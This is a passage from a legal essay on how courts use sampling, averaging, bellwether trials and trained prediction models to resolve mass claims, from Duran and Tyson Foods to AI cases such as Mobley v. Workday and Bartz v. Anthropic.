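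The margin of error was plus or minus 5.14 hours, roughly 43 percent of the estimate, so the true average could easily have been anywhere from 6.7 to 17 hours. The judge had put the amount owed at about $9 million before interest. Applying the same margin to that amount gives a range of about $5 million to nearly $13 million.

The finding that the bank owed money to every class member was no more reliable. The bank's statistician calculated that up to 36 of the 260 members might have had no claim, even if the judge was right about every randomly chosen witness. If there were 36, a random draw of 19 members would miss all of them about one time in twenty. Paying 36 people $57,000 each would cost over $2 million.

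The California Supreme Court threw out the judgment in 2014, and even the employees' lawyers agreed it could not stand. The court's main reason was that the bank had not had a chance to defend itself. The bank had sworn statements from 75 class members, nearly a third of the class, saying they spent most of their time outside the office. Four of them later signed statements for the employees' side, but the trial judge refused to hear any of the 75, or anyone else outside the sample, about how they spent their time.

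The court also examined the sample itself. The trial judge had picked its size without asking either side's experts or finding out how much the employees differed. In an earlier California overtime case, the experts had worked together for months, started with a pilot of 50 people and ended with 295, and got the margin of error below one hour a week. Duran's sample also wasn't really random. It included the two named plaintiffs, whom the lawyers had chosen after replacing four earlier ones who had testified that they mostly worked outside. The judge dropped one person from the draw as atypical. Another ignored his subpoena but remained entitled to the average award. After the draw, the judge gave everyone a second chance to leave the case, and four of the 20 people in the sample left, compared with five of the other 250. Two of the four said that the employees' lawyers had urged them to leave.

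Even so, the decision gives less support to individual proof than Dukes does. The court said it knew of no case giving a defendant a due process right to litigate its defense against every class member. But it said a defendant must be able to challenge the statistical model and show that some people have no claim. The court left open whether sampling can ever prove liability, and accepted that sampling may be appropriate in some overtime cases.

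The employees tried again with a new survey, which put average overtime at 23 hours a week, compared with about 14 in the same expert's 2008 survey. The trial court, now under a different judge, found the new survey unreliable and refused to certify the class. The California Court of Appeal upheld that decision in *Duran v. U.S. Bank Nat. Assn* (2018), more than sixteen years after the first complaint. By then, most of the 260 employees would have had to sue individually, if they still could.

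### Lloyd v Google: the same sum for everyone

A court could avoid overpaying anyone by awarding each person only the minimum that all of them must have lost. Richard Lloyd, a British consumer campaigner, tried something like this against Google. He sued on behalf of about four million iPhone users in England and Wales, alleging that in 2011 and 2012 Google had bypassed the privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser and tracked their browsing to sell advertising. He brought a representative action, an English procedure in which one person can sue on behalf of everyone with the same interest without asking them to sign up. To keep the users' interests the same, he chose not to rely on any user's individual circumstances. He asked for a uniform sum for each user, and the suggested £750 would have come to about £3 billion in total.

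In November 2021, the UK Supreme Court unanimously refused to let Lloyd's claim against Google proceed. Lord Leggatt held that the Data Protection Act 1998, which then applied, compensated people for financial loss or distress caused by a breach, not for the breach itself. Even if the breach alone were enough, a court would need to know what Google had done with each person's data, such as how long the tracking lasted and how sensitive the information was. Lloyd had chosen not to offer that evidence, so the court could consider only what the least affected user had suffered, which might be no more than receiving a tracking file on one visit to one website. Leggatt thought this was too trivial for damages.

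Leggatt accepted that Lloyd could have asked for a declaration that Google had broken the law, which individuals could then have relied on to claim compensation. But he recognized that this would probably not have been worth paying for, since a declaration awards no money and the individual claims are small.

Paying everyone in a group the smallest loss any member suffered never overpays anyone, as averaging can, but one unharmed member reduces the whole group's award to zero. If a hiring tool wrongly marks down one applicant in ten, a group that includes all the applicants would receive no award, because most of its members were unharmed.

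### Rough justice or none

But the women in *Dukes* did not get individual hearings in place of averaging, and most of them probably got nothing. *Personalized Class Actions*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, argues against *Dukes* that if the total is accurate and the plaintiffs are content with rough awards, the defendant has no good reason to object on their behalf. It adds that a rough estimate of what a person lost is better than the wrong figure of zero.

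It is hard to show that average awards come closer to what each woman is owed than no awards at all. In the class of 1,000 women, the errors add up to $3.84 million under averaging and $3.6 million if the court pays nobody. Squaring the errors, which gives large ones more weight, reverses the result. The better argument for averaging is that the women as a group get their $3.6 million and the company pays for what it did.

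The reply also assumes that the plaintiffs have chosen averaging. Parker's asbestos plaintiffs had agreed to average awards, but the women in Dukes had no right to opt out and pursue back pay separately. In an ordinary class action for money, people can opt out, but many who stay in have probably never read the notice. Bone worried about consent even where people give it, because someone with no realistic chance of a trial has little real choice when she agrees to go without one.

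Giving up an individual trial matters more when the claim is larger. Someone with a $200 claim loses almost nothing by giving up a trial she would never have had, so her silence is a fairly safe basis for paying her an average. Someone who lost $10,000 might have found a lawyer, so she has more to lose. Averaging is therefore harder to defend when a few large claims are mixed in than when all the claims are small.

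### What the defendant can demand

Supporters of sampling also argue that a defendant is entitled only to pay the right total, and that how the plaintiffs divide the money is not its concern. Saks and Blanck added that individual trials would almost certainly cost defendants at least as much, once legal fees were included. Abramowicz replies that this assumes everyone would sue individually. Companies presumably oppose sampling because they expect that many people would not.

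That is a good reason to suspect the company's motives, but it doesn't settle what the law requires. Title VII forbids courts to order back pay for any worker whose treatment had a lawful explanation. In the example, an accurate total of $3.6 million still includes $1.44 million for women in that position. A legislature could decide that only the total matters, and Ontario has gone some way toward that, but a judge would have a hard time reading that rule into Title VII.

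The argument also depends on getting the total right, and the bank in Duran could not have known whether it was paying several million dollars too much.

### Replacing the average with a prediction

A court might meet the objection that averages ignore individual differences by using a formula that accounts for them. Peter Salib proposed in 2022 that courts try a sample of claims and train an AI model on the results. The model would then predict what each remaining class member would have won, using facts such as her job, location and work history. *Personalized Class Actions* goes further and suggests that pay cases don't need sample trials. An expert could compare each woman's pay with that of men in the same store who had the same experience and performance scores, and her award would be any shortfall.

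This would reduce the overpayment and underpayment in the table, perhaps by a lot, where the employer's records contain the relevant facts. Bone pointed out in 1993 that any formula that saves much money has to leave out facts that are expensive to find. A personnel file may show a woman's performance scores without showing that a biased manager gave them. Abramowicz doubts that the justices would accept even a well-calibrated formula. If they object that nobody heard her, predicting the outcome of her case does not meet that objection.

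### Awards that either side can contest

In a 2015 article, Jay Tidmarsh proposed a way to use sampling while still allowing individual hearings. The court would try randomly chosen cases and provisionally award the average to everyone else. Either side could reject that figure in a particular case and present evidence specific to that case. If neither did, the award would stand.

Suppose that for the 1,000 women, a hearing costs each side $5,000 and always reaches the right answer, and that nobody settles. A woman who lost $10,000 will reject her $3,600 award, because spending $5,000 on a hearing gets her $6,400 more. The company won't contest any of the other awards, since it can save at most $3,600 on each. It ends up paying $3 million to the 300 women with the largest losses and $2.52 million to the other 700, a total of $5.52 million, which is about 50% more than it owes. If a hearing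 costs only $1,000, the company gains by contesting every award that is too high, the women with large losses contest theirs, and the court has to hear all 1,000 cases. Abramowicz makes this second point more generally, arguing that the plan turns back into ordinary litigation where the stakes are high enough and the claims differ.

Tidmarsh suggested that whoever rejects the provisional award should pay the other side's legal fees. At $5,000 a side, a woman would then have to spend $10,000 to gain $6,400, so she would accept the average. This keeps the total right, but by making her hearing too expensive to use.

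For $200 claims, nobody would contest the provisional award, so it would in practice be final. The law would still have offered both sides a hearing, which may be all that due process requires. Robodebt is a reason for caution, because welfare recipients could also correct the averaged figure by sending in evidence, and the government still collected money from hundreds of thousands of them.

Abramowicz mainly objects that judges have no general power to enter provisional judgments or create new rules about who pays the lawyers. Tidmarsh himself thought legislation would be the prudent way to make these changes.

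### Pooling claims before the lawsuit

Abramowicz's own plan tries to avoid the need for new law. Claimants would combine their claims by contract before they sue, so that the court never has to decide one person's case on the basis of another's. They could form a partnership, transfer their claims to it, and agree in advance how to divide whatever it wins. The partnership would then be the only plaintiff. Or they could keep their claims and agree to split the proceeds, say 60 percent to one and 40 percent to another. They could also put the claims in a trust and let a trustee set the shares later.

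The partnership would not have time to present thousands of claims at trial, so an expert would draw a random sample and explain to the jury how he drew it, and the partnership would present evidence on those claims. To prove that he had not tried several draws and kept the best one, the expert could publish his computer code beforehand and take the last missing number from a future lottery. The defendant could present evidence about any claim, in or out of the sample. The jury would decide a single total for the partnership as one plaintiff, and the partners would divide it under their agreement.

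Courts already accept samples from a single plaintiff, but they were slow to do so. In the 1950s the retailer Sears sued a California city for a refund of overpaid sales tax, which it estimated at $27,000 from a random sample of working days. The court insisted on a check of every transaction, which put the overpayment at $26,750.22.

Several things could stop the plan. Old legal doctrines restrict stirring up lawsuits, meddling in other people's, or pursuing them for a share of the proceeds. Some states have relaxed these rules for companies that finance lawsuits. Abramowicz thinks courts should be more comfortable with a partnership of the victims themselves, but he does not claim that such a partnership is clearly legal. A judge could also decide that the claims are too different to hear together and order separate trials. Claimants who only share proceeds each remain plaintiffs and have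 to show that their claims arose from the same events or a connected series of them.

For diffuse harm, the cost of signing people up may be a bigger obstacle. Each partner has to opt in, and finding and enrolling someone with a $200 claim can use up much of the $200. The partners also have to agree on shares. Abramowicz expects people with stronger claims to bargain for more, but a rejected job applicant who doesn't know whether the software marked her down has no basis for asking for more. A partnership of such applicants would probably split the money equally, which is still averaging, although the people who bear its errors would have agreed to it.

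## The case for samples as evidence about one shared system

Abramowicz's partnership needs claimants to sign up before anyone draws a sample. Other lawyers would keep the ordinary class action and use the sample only to prove one fact about the defendant's conduct that matters to every member. Each member would rely on that fact as she could in her own suit. Supporters think this suits AI because the main thing to prove is often how one piece of software behaves. Even the *Dukes* majority left room for a case about one biased test.

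### Tyson Foods and the missing minutes

The leading case arose at a Tyson Foods pork plant in Storm Lake, Iowa, where workers in the kill, cut and retrim departments had to put on and take off protective gear each shift. Tyson paid them for time at their workstations and, from 1998, for four more minutes a day, its estimate of dressing time. From 2007 it paid some workers for four to eight minutes and others for none. It never recorded how long dressing took. Federal law requires overtime pay for work beyond 40 hours a week, so many claims depended on whether the unrecorded minutes took a worker past 40.

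The workers' lawyers used two experts to fill the gap. Kenneth Mericle, an industrial relations expert, made 744 video observations of workers dressing and undressing, timed them, and averaged the results by department, which gave 18 minutes a day for cut and retrim and 21.25 for kill. Liesl Fox then took each worker's own time records, added the department's average, and subtracted any dressing time Tyson had already paid for. For a kill worker on a six-day week, the average comes to 2.125 hours a week. The table applies her method to three such workers. The first two come from the court's opinion, and the third is invented. The last column shows the result if the true average was 15 minutes.

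| Kill worker | Hours at workstation | Dressing hours already paid | Unpaid overtime at 21.25 minutes a day | Unpaid overtime at 15 minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39.125 | 1 | 0.25 hours | None |
| B | 38 | 1 | None | None |
| C | 42 | 1 | 1.125 hours | 0.5 hours |

Fox found that 212 of the 3,344 class members had no claim and that Tyson owed the rest about $6.7 million. The jury awarded $2.9 million. Tyson argued on appeal that workers wore different gear and took different amounts of time to put it on, so an average hid differences that should have prevented a class action. It wanted a general rule against representative proof in class actions.

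In *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court refused, by six votes to two, to bar such samples from all class actions. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that whether a court may accept a sample depends on the sample's purpose and on the law behind the claim. One way for the workers to justify using Mericle's study as a class was to show that a reasonable jury could have relied on it to find each worker's hours if she had sued alone. Kennedy thought the study met this standard. If the workers had brought 3,344 separate suits, each would probably have had to introduce the same study, because Tyson had no records of the disputed time.

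In Cimino, the sampled average replaced everything about an absent claimant's case, including whether the defendant's product had made him ill. In Tyson, it replaced only one number. Each worker's own time records determined the rest, so Fox could tell that 212 workers should get nothing.

### The 1946 rule on missing records

A worker suing alone could use a study of other people because of a rule the U.S. Supreme Court set in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946). Workers at a Michigan pottery factory wanted pay for the minutes they spent walking from the time clocks to their benches and getting ready to work. An appeals court had dismissed their claim, partly because it considered an estimated average insufficient proof. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that the law made employers responsible for recording hours and that demanding exact proof from workers would reward an employer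 who kept no proper records.

Under the Mt. Clemens rule, a worker first shows that her employer did not properly pay her for some of her work. She then offers enough evidence to show how much of this work she did "as a matter of just and reasonable inference". The employer can respond with precise evidence of the hours or show that her inference is unreasonable. If it does neither, the court may award an approximate sum. Congress soon narrowed what counts as paid work, but courts still use the Mt. Clemens rule about proof.

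In 1946 the Court allowed approximation only for the amount of a loss that had certainly occurred. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in Tyson, argued that the majority had gone further. The pottery workers all said they already worked 40 hours, so any extra minute was overtime. At Tyson, the estimate also determined whether some workers had a claim at all. By Fox's own account, another 282 would have no claim if Mericle's averages were even slightly too high, and 110 more would drop out at 15 minutes a day.

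Thomas also thought the study failed Kennedy's own test. In Mericle's data, cut and retrim workers took from 35 seconds to over ten minutes to put on their gear at their lockers. The kill department's average for that task was 6.4 minutes, but one worker, Donald Brown, testified that he needed about two. Thomas doubted that Brown could have won his own suit with a study that his testimony contradicted. The objection is serious, and the majority's answer was mostly procedural. Tyson had not asked the trial judge to exclude the study as unsound or called an expert to rebut it, so how far to trust the average was a question for the jury. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that 744 observations were enough.

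Chief Justice John Roberts joined the majority but pointed out a different problem. The jury had awarded less than half of what Fox calculated, so it must have thought at least one of the averages was too high. It never said how many minutes it had found for each department, so nobody could tell which workers had passed 40 hours, and federal courts may not order payment to people who have suffered no injury. The workers' lawyers had asked for two stages, with the jury deciding the dressing time first and Fox's method then settling the individual payments, but Tyson had insisted on a single proceeding. A court using a sample to find a common number should have the jury state that number.

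### How far the ruling reaches

The two leading academic readings of Tyson differ on how much the missing records matter. Abramowicz compares them using a hypothetical in which security cameras filmed every worker dressing throughout the years in question and Tyson kept the tapes. Could the workers still prove their hours with a random sample of tapes?

On Jonah Gelbach's reading, a worker with a tape of herself doing the job probably could not rely on a study of other workers. He thinks such a study is useful as a substitute for direct evidence, which she already has. If every worker had a tape, each would have to use her own, and the class action would fail. Abramowicz thinks Gelbach's approach could lead to the opposite answer, because the rules of evidence do not generally require the best proof. People often offer cheaper evidence, and films of other workers doing the same job are some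 evidence of how long she took.

Bone treats missing records as one kind of obstacle to enforcement that leaves many injured people without compensation. He would let a court use a sample to overcome such an obstacle after weighing two other things. One is how the law in question balances the risk of paying people who are owed nothing against the risk of not paying people who are owed something. The other is how much the group's members differ, since a sample is weaker evidence about each member when they differ more. He would probably allow the sample of tapes. He admits that there are other reasonable readings.

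For AI, the disagreement may matter less than it seems. Companies often keep logs of what their systems did, and a log is direct evidence, like the tapes. If the complaint is that a chatbot quoted customers the wrong price, Gelbach's reading favors using each customer's own log. But if the complaint is that a hiring tool marked people down unfairly, the log shows only the score an applicant got, not the score a fair tool would have given her. That second score never existed, so some kind of study has to estimate it whichever reading is right.

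Lower courts have often refused to extend Tyson. Abramowicz cites a 2021 Georgia case in which car owners challenged an insurer's formula for calculating how much value a car loses after an accident. The insurer had used one formula, but the court would not certify the class because, without the formula, each car's loss would have to be calculated separately. In 2016 a California court refused to extend Tyson even to a dispute over unpaid working time at the retailer AutoZone. OnLabor's *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*, a labor-law blog commentary, offers an explanation that fits these outcomes. The Tyson workers already shared a policy, and the sample only measured how much it had cost them. The Georgia case suggests that a shared formula may not be enough if there is no shared way to calculate the loss.

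### When AI makes claims more alike

According to legal scholarship on AI class actions, claims become more alike when one algorithm replaces many human decision-makers, although another effect works in the opposite direction. If Wal-Mart had set pay with a single program, lawyers for the 1.5 million women in the class action against it could have tested the program for bias and asked why the company adopted it, and the answers would have mattered to every woman in the class.

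Tenants have made this kind of argument against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Medical providers have made it against MultiPlan, whose pricing tool helps hundreds of insurers decide what to pay providers. In both disputes, the plaintiffs said many separate companies had in effect handed their pricing to one system. RealPage's side answered that the software only makes recommendations and that each landlord decides what to charge. A sample can help settle this by showing how often landlords accept the recommendations. If they accept 95 percent, the software explains nearly everyone's rent, but if they accept 40 percent, a court has to look at what each landlord did.

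AI can also make claims less alike by personalizing something that used to be uniform. If a brokerage replaced a printed list of funds with a chatbot that discusses each customer's finances, no two customers would have the same conversation. Most language models also have some randomness built in, so two customers with identical savings and goals may get different advice, as may one customer who asks twice.

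How much the differences between conversations matter depends on what the law requires customers to prove. If each customer has to show that a false statement misled her, a court needs to know what the chatbot told her, and a sample of other people's conversations can't show that. If the rule forbids a broker from designing advice around its own profits, the differences hardly matter. An expert could give the chatbot the same customer profile 1,000 times and count how often it recommends the funds that earn the firm most. If it does so 300 times, and a neutral chatbot would do so 200 times, the test shows a bias that every such customer faced. The chatbot's randomness doesn't prevent this, because the expert is measuring a rate. Human advisers also vary, so a class action over a chatbot's advice may be no harder to bring than one over theirs.

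### Rerunning decisions through a sound model

Software can process the same data again, so claimants can prove individual claims with a method Mericle did not have. Suppose a company sells a negligently designed tool that screens medical scans for early cancer, and another tool available at the time meets the proper standard. A patient has a valid claim if the company's tool missed her cancer, the other tool would have caught it, and the delay harmed her.

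Suppose 1,000 of the people screened had cancer and the bad tool missed 300 of them. The plaintiffs' experts run those 300 scans through the sound tool, which finds cancer in 180. The other 120 patients have no claim, because good screening would have missed them too. Each of the 180 still has to show what the delay did to her, but nobody needs to hire a radiologist to argue over each scan. The sample is used earlier, when the experts test the sound tool on several hundred patients whose diagnoses are already certain, and the judge or jury decides whether to trust it.

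This procedure should pass Kennedy's test, since a patient suing alone could offer the sound tool's reading of her own scan. It also avoids the main objection to averaging, because no patient's result comes from someone else's claim.

The weak point is the choice of the second model. Several models may all meet the proper standard and still disagree about the same patient, which makes any one of them doubtful evidence about her. If the sound tool were set to be more sensitive, it might find 220 of the 300 cancers but send many more healthy people for needless biopsies. The company would then owe 40 more people because of a setting that experts could reasonably dispute, though they would have to dispute it only once. Using a model trained on data that did not exist when the patients were scanned would also hold the company to a standard it could not have met.

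Rerunning cases through a second model works best when the correct answer eventually becomes known, as it usually does with cancer. In hiring, nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so the second model's score is only another estimate. Comparing results across thousands of applicants can still show that the first model treats older people worse.

### Salib's trained model

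*Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* (Salib, 2022) goes further and proposes using a model trained on a jury's decisions in a sample of claims to answer the remaining individual questions as well. The model would use only facts that are cheap to collect for everyone, such as medical records and sworn questionnaires. The lawyers would hold back some of the jury's decisions and check whether the model predicted them correctly before using it to decide the rest.

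The earlier comparison of averages with trials gives a rough idea of how accurate the model must be. In that comparison, C was the spread of true values among claimants and J was the typical error of a single trial. A model that explains a share r of the variation in true values has a typical error of about C√(1 − r), ignoring any error from training on a limited sample. With C at $80,000 and J at $60,000, that error is smaller than a single trial's once r exceeds 1 − (J/C)², or about 44 percent. That seems achievable where the records contain the facts that matter.

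Learning even that much takes examples, however, and each example is a small trial. Salib accepts that training may need a larger sample than ordinary statistics would. In Duran, 21 class members testified in a trial that lasted 40 court days, and at that pace hearing 500 would take more than 900 court days. Salib expects many questions to depend mainly on documents, which would go faster. The model also learns from a single jury. If that jury is unusually harsh, the model's verdicts will be harsh on the defendant in every remaining case, whereas the mistakes of separate juries would partly cancel out.

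Salib considers two other objections. The first is that an algorithm may discriminate even without data on race, by inferring race from other facts. He answers that the rules of evidence and other trial safeguards make jury decisions better training data than most, and that the algorithm should be no more biased than the jury. The second is that nobody can fully explain how a complex model reaches its answers. He answers that juries give no reasons either, and that courts control them through procedure. This second answer seems stronger, since an expert can change one fact in a file and see whether the model's decision changes, which nobody can do with a jury.

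The proposal doesn't fit Kennedy's test. A plaintiff suing alone could offer a sound tool's reading of her scan, but a court would hardly accept a predicted jury verdict as proof of her claim. Salib replies that the test cannot fully explain which statistical proof courts accept. Judges invented the Mt. Clemens rule and the other accepted kinds, and a court had to decide whether each was good enough when it was new. He thinks accuracy about individuals guided those decisions, and his model would provide it. If Abramowicz is right that the justices care about whether anyone heard the claimant, accuracy is not enough. Salib also offers a weaker version in which either side can challenge the model's answer, but for small claims it has the same limits as Tidmarsh's provisional awards.

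### Mobley v. Workday

The Workday case will test how much of this carries over to a real AI system. Judge Lin's May 2025 order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), decided only whether Mobley and four other plaintiffs over forty could notify similar applicants. Workday argued that applicants' qualifications vary and that its tools can work differently for each employer, for example because a tool may train itself on that employer's workforce. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Lin held that neither difference mattered at this stage. Mobley had adequately alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's AI recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The applicants' shared injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms.

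She did not find that the software is biased, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that the bar at this first step is low. Under the order, the plaintiffs must still show at the second step that Workday's AI did not recommend the people who joined. The notice process uses records to check part of this. After an applicant submits a form, an administrator finds out whether the employers they applied to had switched on the AI features. The deadline for joining was March 7, 2026, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026) by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb. Lin will consider the second step at the hearing in March 2027.

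On liability, the claim fits Kennedy's test well, though lost wages would still need individual evidence. Even an applicant suing alone for disparate impact has to prove that the tool screens out older people at a higher rate, which she can do only with evidence about many other applicants. Everyone in the collective would need the same study, just as every Tyson worker needed Mericle's. An expert might take stored applications, change only the details that suggest age, such as a graduation year, and compare the scores before and after. Another might compare the results of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications.

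Much then depends on whether the tools differ by employer, as Workday claims. If all employers use the same model, a test on 400 applications is evidence about all of them. If each of the 112 employers with a challenged feature has in effect its own model, the expert needs 400 applications from each, or 44,800 in total. Testing that many takes little computing, but the results might show bias at 30 employers and none at the other 82. The court would then face 112 separate questions instead of the single policy that Lin accepted at the first stage. Lawyers could still group applicants by employer, but the groups would be smaller and there would be more disputes.

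Private lawsuits of this kind matter more now that the government has changed its position. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, had supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate impact theory.

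### Bartz v. Anthropic and a searchable list

Sometimes the records are good enough that nobody needs a sample. In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued the AI developer Anthropic for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not. The next month he certified a class of copyright owners whose books were among the roughly seven million copies in two pirate collections that Anthropic had downloaded.

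The lawyers could identify the class members largely by looking up books. They matched the catalogs of the pirate collections against copyright registrations, removed duplicates, and ended with a searchable list of about 480,000 works. American copyright law also lets the owner of a registered work claim at least $750 without proving any loss, so nobody had to estimate each author's loss. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a work. Judge Alsup had refused to include a third pirate collection, though the alleged wrong was the same, because its files were harder to match to particular books.

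### Why claims against developers are easier to prove together

The authors sued over something Anthropic did once to each book, before any customer used its models. If they had complained instead that the models reproduce passages from their books, they would have had to find the outputs, compare each with the original, and determine whether the user had deliberately provoked the copying. The answers would differ between books and between conversations. Even if a sample showed that the models reproduce one book in fifty, an author would not know whether hers was among them.

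The same applies outside copyright. A developer trains a model, another company adapts it for medicine, a hospital buys it, and a doctor uses it on a patient. If the law makes the developer responsible for careless design, the same documents and tests are evidence in every patient's case. If it makes the doctor responsible for relying on a bad recommendation, each patient has a separate case about what the doctor saw and knew. So when lawmakers choose whom to hold liable, they also affect whether class actions are possible, even if they are thinking only about fault.

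They can also change what victims have to prove. A job applicant sued the pharmacy chain CVS over a video interview that an AI system scored, arguing that the interview amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts bans in hiring. On that theory, everyone who took the interview has a claim, whatever their score. Illinois's law on biometric data, such as face scans, works similarly against companies that collect it without consent. Under rules like these, plaintiffs hardly need a sample, because the only individual question is whether the company used the system on them.

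A fixed payment to everyone goes partly to people who lost nothing. Paying $100 to each of a system's 100 million users would total $10 billion, however much harm the system did. A developer may also have little control over how others use its product, and some AI tools may be more like word processors, whose makers are not responsible for the lies people type on them. A rule that makes developers responsible helps a class only if private individuals can sue under it. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required developers of certain systems to take reasonable care against discrimination but left enforcement to the state's attorney general.

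Where people can recover only their actual losses, proving a developer's fault for the whole group doesn't establish whether that fault harmed each person or how much each person lost. If those claims are large enough to bring separately, the two sides usually negotiate, so they need some idea of what a jury would award.

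## The case for test trials that guide settlement

Lawyers negotiating over thousands of separate lawsuits need some idea of what juries would award. They usually get it from bellwether trials, in which a jury hears one case from the group. Supporters like the method because it gives some of the benefit of a sample without forcing the result on anyone else.

### From thousands of lawsuits to a few trials

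A panel of federal judges decides which lawsuits go into multidistrict litigation (MDL), where one judge handles them before trial. The cases need to share only one question of fact, and the panel can move them without the parties' consent. *Herding Sheep-Shaped Cats (and Other Creatures)* (Song, 2025), a law review article on how judges choose test cases, cites an estimate that one in two claims filed in the federal courts in 2020 joined an MDL. According to court statistics for 2023, only 2.2 percent of resolved MDL claims had gone back to the courts they came from. California has its own version for state lawsuits, the Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding.

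The judge often begins by having every claimant fill in a fact sheet about what happened and how badly it hurt her. The judge and the lawyers then sort the cases into categories, choose a pool of up to about thirty in which the two sides exchange evidence, and pick a few of those for trial. Some judges draw the first pool at random, but they routinely ask for the lawyers' views afterwards. No statute or federal rule governs the choice. A judge in multidistrict litigation can try a case from another district only if the parties consent. Otherwise, the case must return to that district for trial.

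The name "bellwether" comes from the practice of hanging a bell on a wether, a male sheep, so that the flock would follow it. But the verdict in a bellwether trial decides only the case that the jury heard, because the other claimants and the company have a right to a jury in the remaining cases. A court may sometimes bar a company from disputing a point that it has already contested and lost, but it cannot hold the company's wins against claimants who took no part in those trials.

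### From a few verdicts to a settlement grid

Settlement talks in an MDL are usually about one lump sum for all of a law firm's clients. The company cares more about how many clients accept than about how they divide the money, so it usually keeps the right to walk away if too few accept. The plaintiffs' side then divides the sum with a settlement grid, which assigns dollar values to facts about each client. A hypothetical grid for a drug that causes heart attacks might start at $100,000, add $50,000 for patients under 50 and subtract $40,000 for smokers. A 45-year-old smoker would then get $110,000.

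Even this tiny grid has three numbers to estimate. A common statistical rule of thumb is to have at least ten observations per number, which here means thirty trials. Song mentions an MDL in which the judge selected four. Lawyers therefore have to fill in much of a grid from medical studies, earlier verdicts on similar products and their own experience.

The litigation over Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a clinical trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, went from test trials to a settlement. By Merck's count, juries in state and federal courts had decided twelve cases for the company and five for plaintiffs by late 2007. The first verdict awarded $253 million to a Texas widow, which a state cap would have cut to about $26 million and which an appeals court later threw out. In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion, or roughly $100,000 for each of the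 47,000 or so people who had sued. The deal required at least 85 percent of those eligible to accept, and nearly all did. Administrators gave each claim points based on the severity of the injury and the patient's age, length of use and other risk factors.

Although the company won twelve of seventeen verdicts, it still had reason to pay a large settlement because it could lose some of the remaining cases. If plaintiffs win 30 percent of trials and collect an average of $500,000 when they do, each untried case is worth about $150,000 before legal costs. A mixed record is enough to set a price, but neither the record nor the settlement shows whether the drug caused a particular patient's heart attack.

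A test case can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the other claims. Song describes an MDL over faulty General Motors ignition switches, with about 3,000 plaintiffs and six planned test trials. The first case collapsed because the plaintiff had committed perjury, and the second plaintiff failed to prove causation. By Song's account, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer then settled most of the remaining claims based on these two results, and the judge overruled a group of plaintiffs who objected. One plaintiff's lies are not evidence about another's injuries, so if that account is right, the settlement amount was based on very little evidence about the remaining claims.

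### The rule in In re Chevron

The Fifth Circuit set out what a court would need before applying test trial results to people outside the trials in *In re Chevron U.S.A.* (1997). More than 3,000 people had complained that their Houston neighborhood stood on an old oil waste pit. The trial judge planned to let each side pick 15 cases, try those 30, and apply the findings on Chevron's general liability and causation to everyone else. Robert Parker, who had been the trial judge in the Texas asbestos litigation before joining the appeals court, wrote the opinion.

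Parker thought test trials were a sound way to encourage settlement, and perhaps to resolve common issues. But he held that a judge must find that the tried cases represent the whole group before using their results in other cases. That finding normally requires statistical evidence that identifies the characteristics that matter and comes from a random sample large enough to give the desired level of confidence. The 30 cases the parties picked did not qualify because they were the "best" and "worst" claims. The court let the 30 trials go ahead but barred any use of their results in the other cases.

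Judge Edith Jones agreed with the outcome but doubted that even a perfect sample could bind people who had not had a trial. A year later the same court threw out Parker's sampled asbestos verdicts, which made her doubt look well founded. Chevron's test is still useful for judging test trials, but it does not govern settlement talks, where the two sides can rely on a bad sample without a judge's permission.

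### Bellwethers as a sample

Song's article examines what courts would do differently if they treated test trials as a sampling problem. It relies on statistical theory and earlier studies of tort awards, and doesn't test the method on an actual group of cases. Its main conclusion is that a handful of trials can estimate the total value of all the claims and very little else.

Test trials cannot settle liability for the group, because a plaintiff wins in full whenever the probability of liability is above one half. Song imagines ten plaintiffs, six with a 50.1 percent chance that the company is liable to them and four with a 0.1 percent chance. Six of the ten verdicts would go against the company, although the average probability is only about 30 percent. Dollar amounts don't have this problem, because a dollar is worth the same for every plaintiff, however different their cases.

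Estimating the total still requires a representative sample, and lawyers have no reason to pick one. Each side nominates the cases it expects to win. Edward Cheng has defended this practice on the ground that extreme cases can reveal the average. Weighing the largest and smallest eggs in a box gives a good estimate of the average weight because eggs vary about equally in both directions. Claim values are more lopsided, since no claim can be worth less than nothing, many are worth nothing, and a few are worth a great deal.

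In an invented example of 1,000 claims, juries would award nothing in 600, $100,000 in 300, $500,000 in 90 and $5 million in the last ten. The table shows the average award under different ways of choosing cases for trial, assuming lawyers on both sides can tell what a claim is worth.

| How cases reach a verdict | Average award |
|---|---|
| The court tries all 1,000 | $125,000 |
| Each side picks its five best cases | $2,500,000 |
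| The court draws cases at random, and none settle | $125,000 over many draws |
| The court draws at random, and the company settles every case worth $500,000 or more | $33,000 |

In this example, party selection overstates the average twentyfold. In real litigation it could instead understate the average, because a company that sees its opponents' five best cases on the trial list has a strong incentive to settle them quietly. Song notes that replacing a settled case with another random one doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the company would settle the strong replacements too, and the verdicts would still average $33,000.

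Song recommends that judges use fact sheets to remove clearly meritless claims, sort the rest into groups of similar cases where they can, and draw test cases at random from each group. To decide how many cases to try, a judge could have an expert use a computer to generate imaginary claims with a realistic spread of values and check how far samples of different sizes miss the true average. Judges could also ask both sides to agree in advance to try every case drawn, although no court has confirmed that such an agreement is enforceable. Alternatively, they could require the parties to disclose settlement amounts. The trials would determine only the total, which the plaintiffs would divide using other information.

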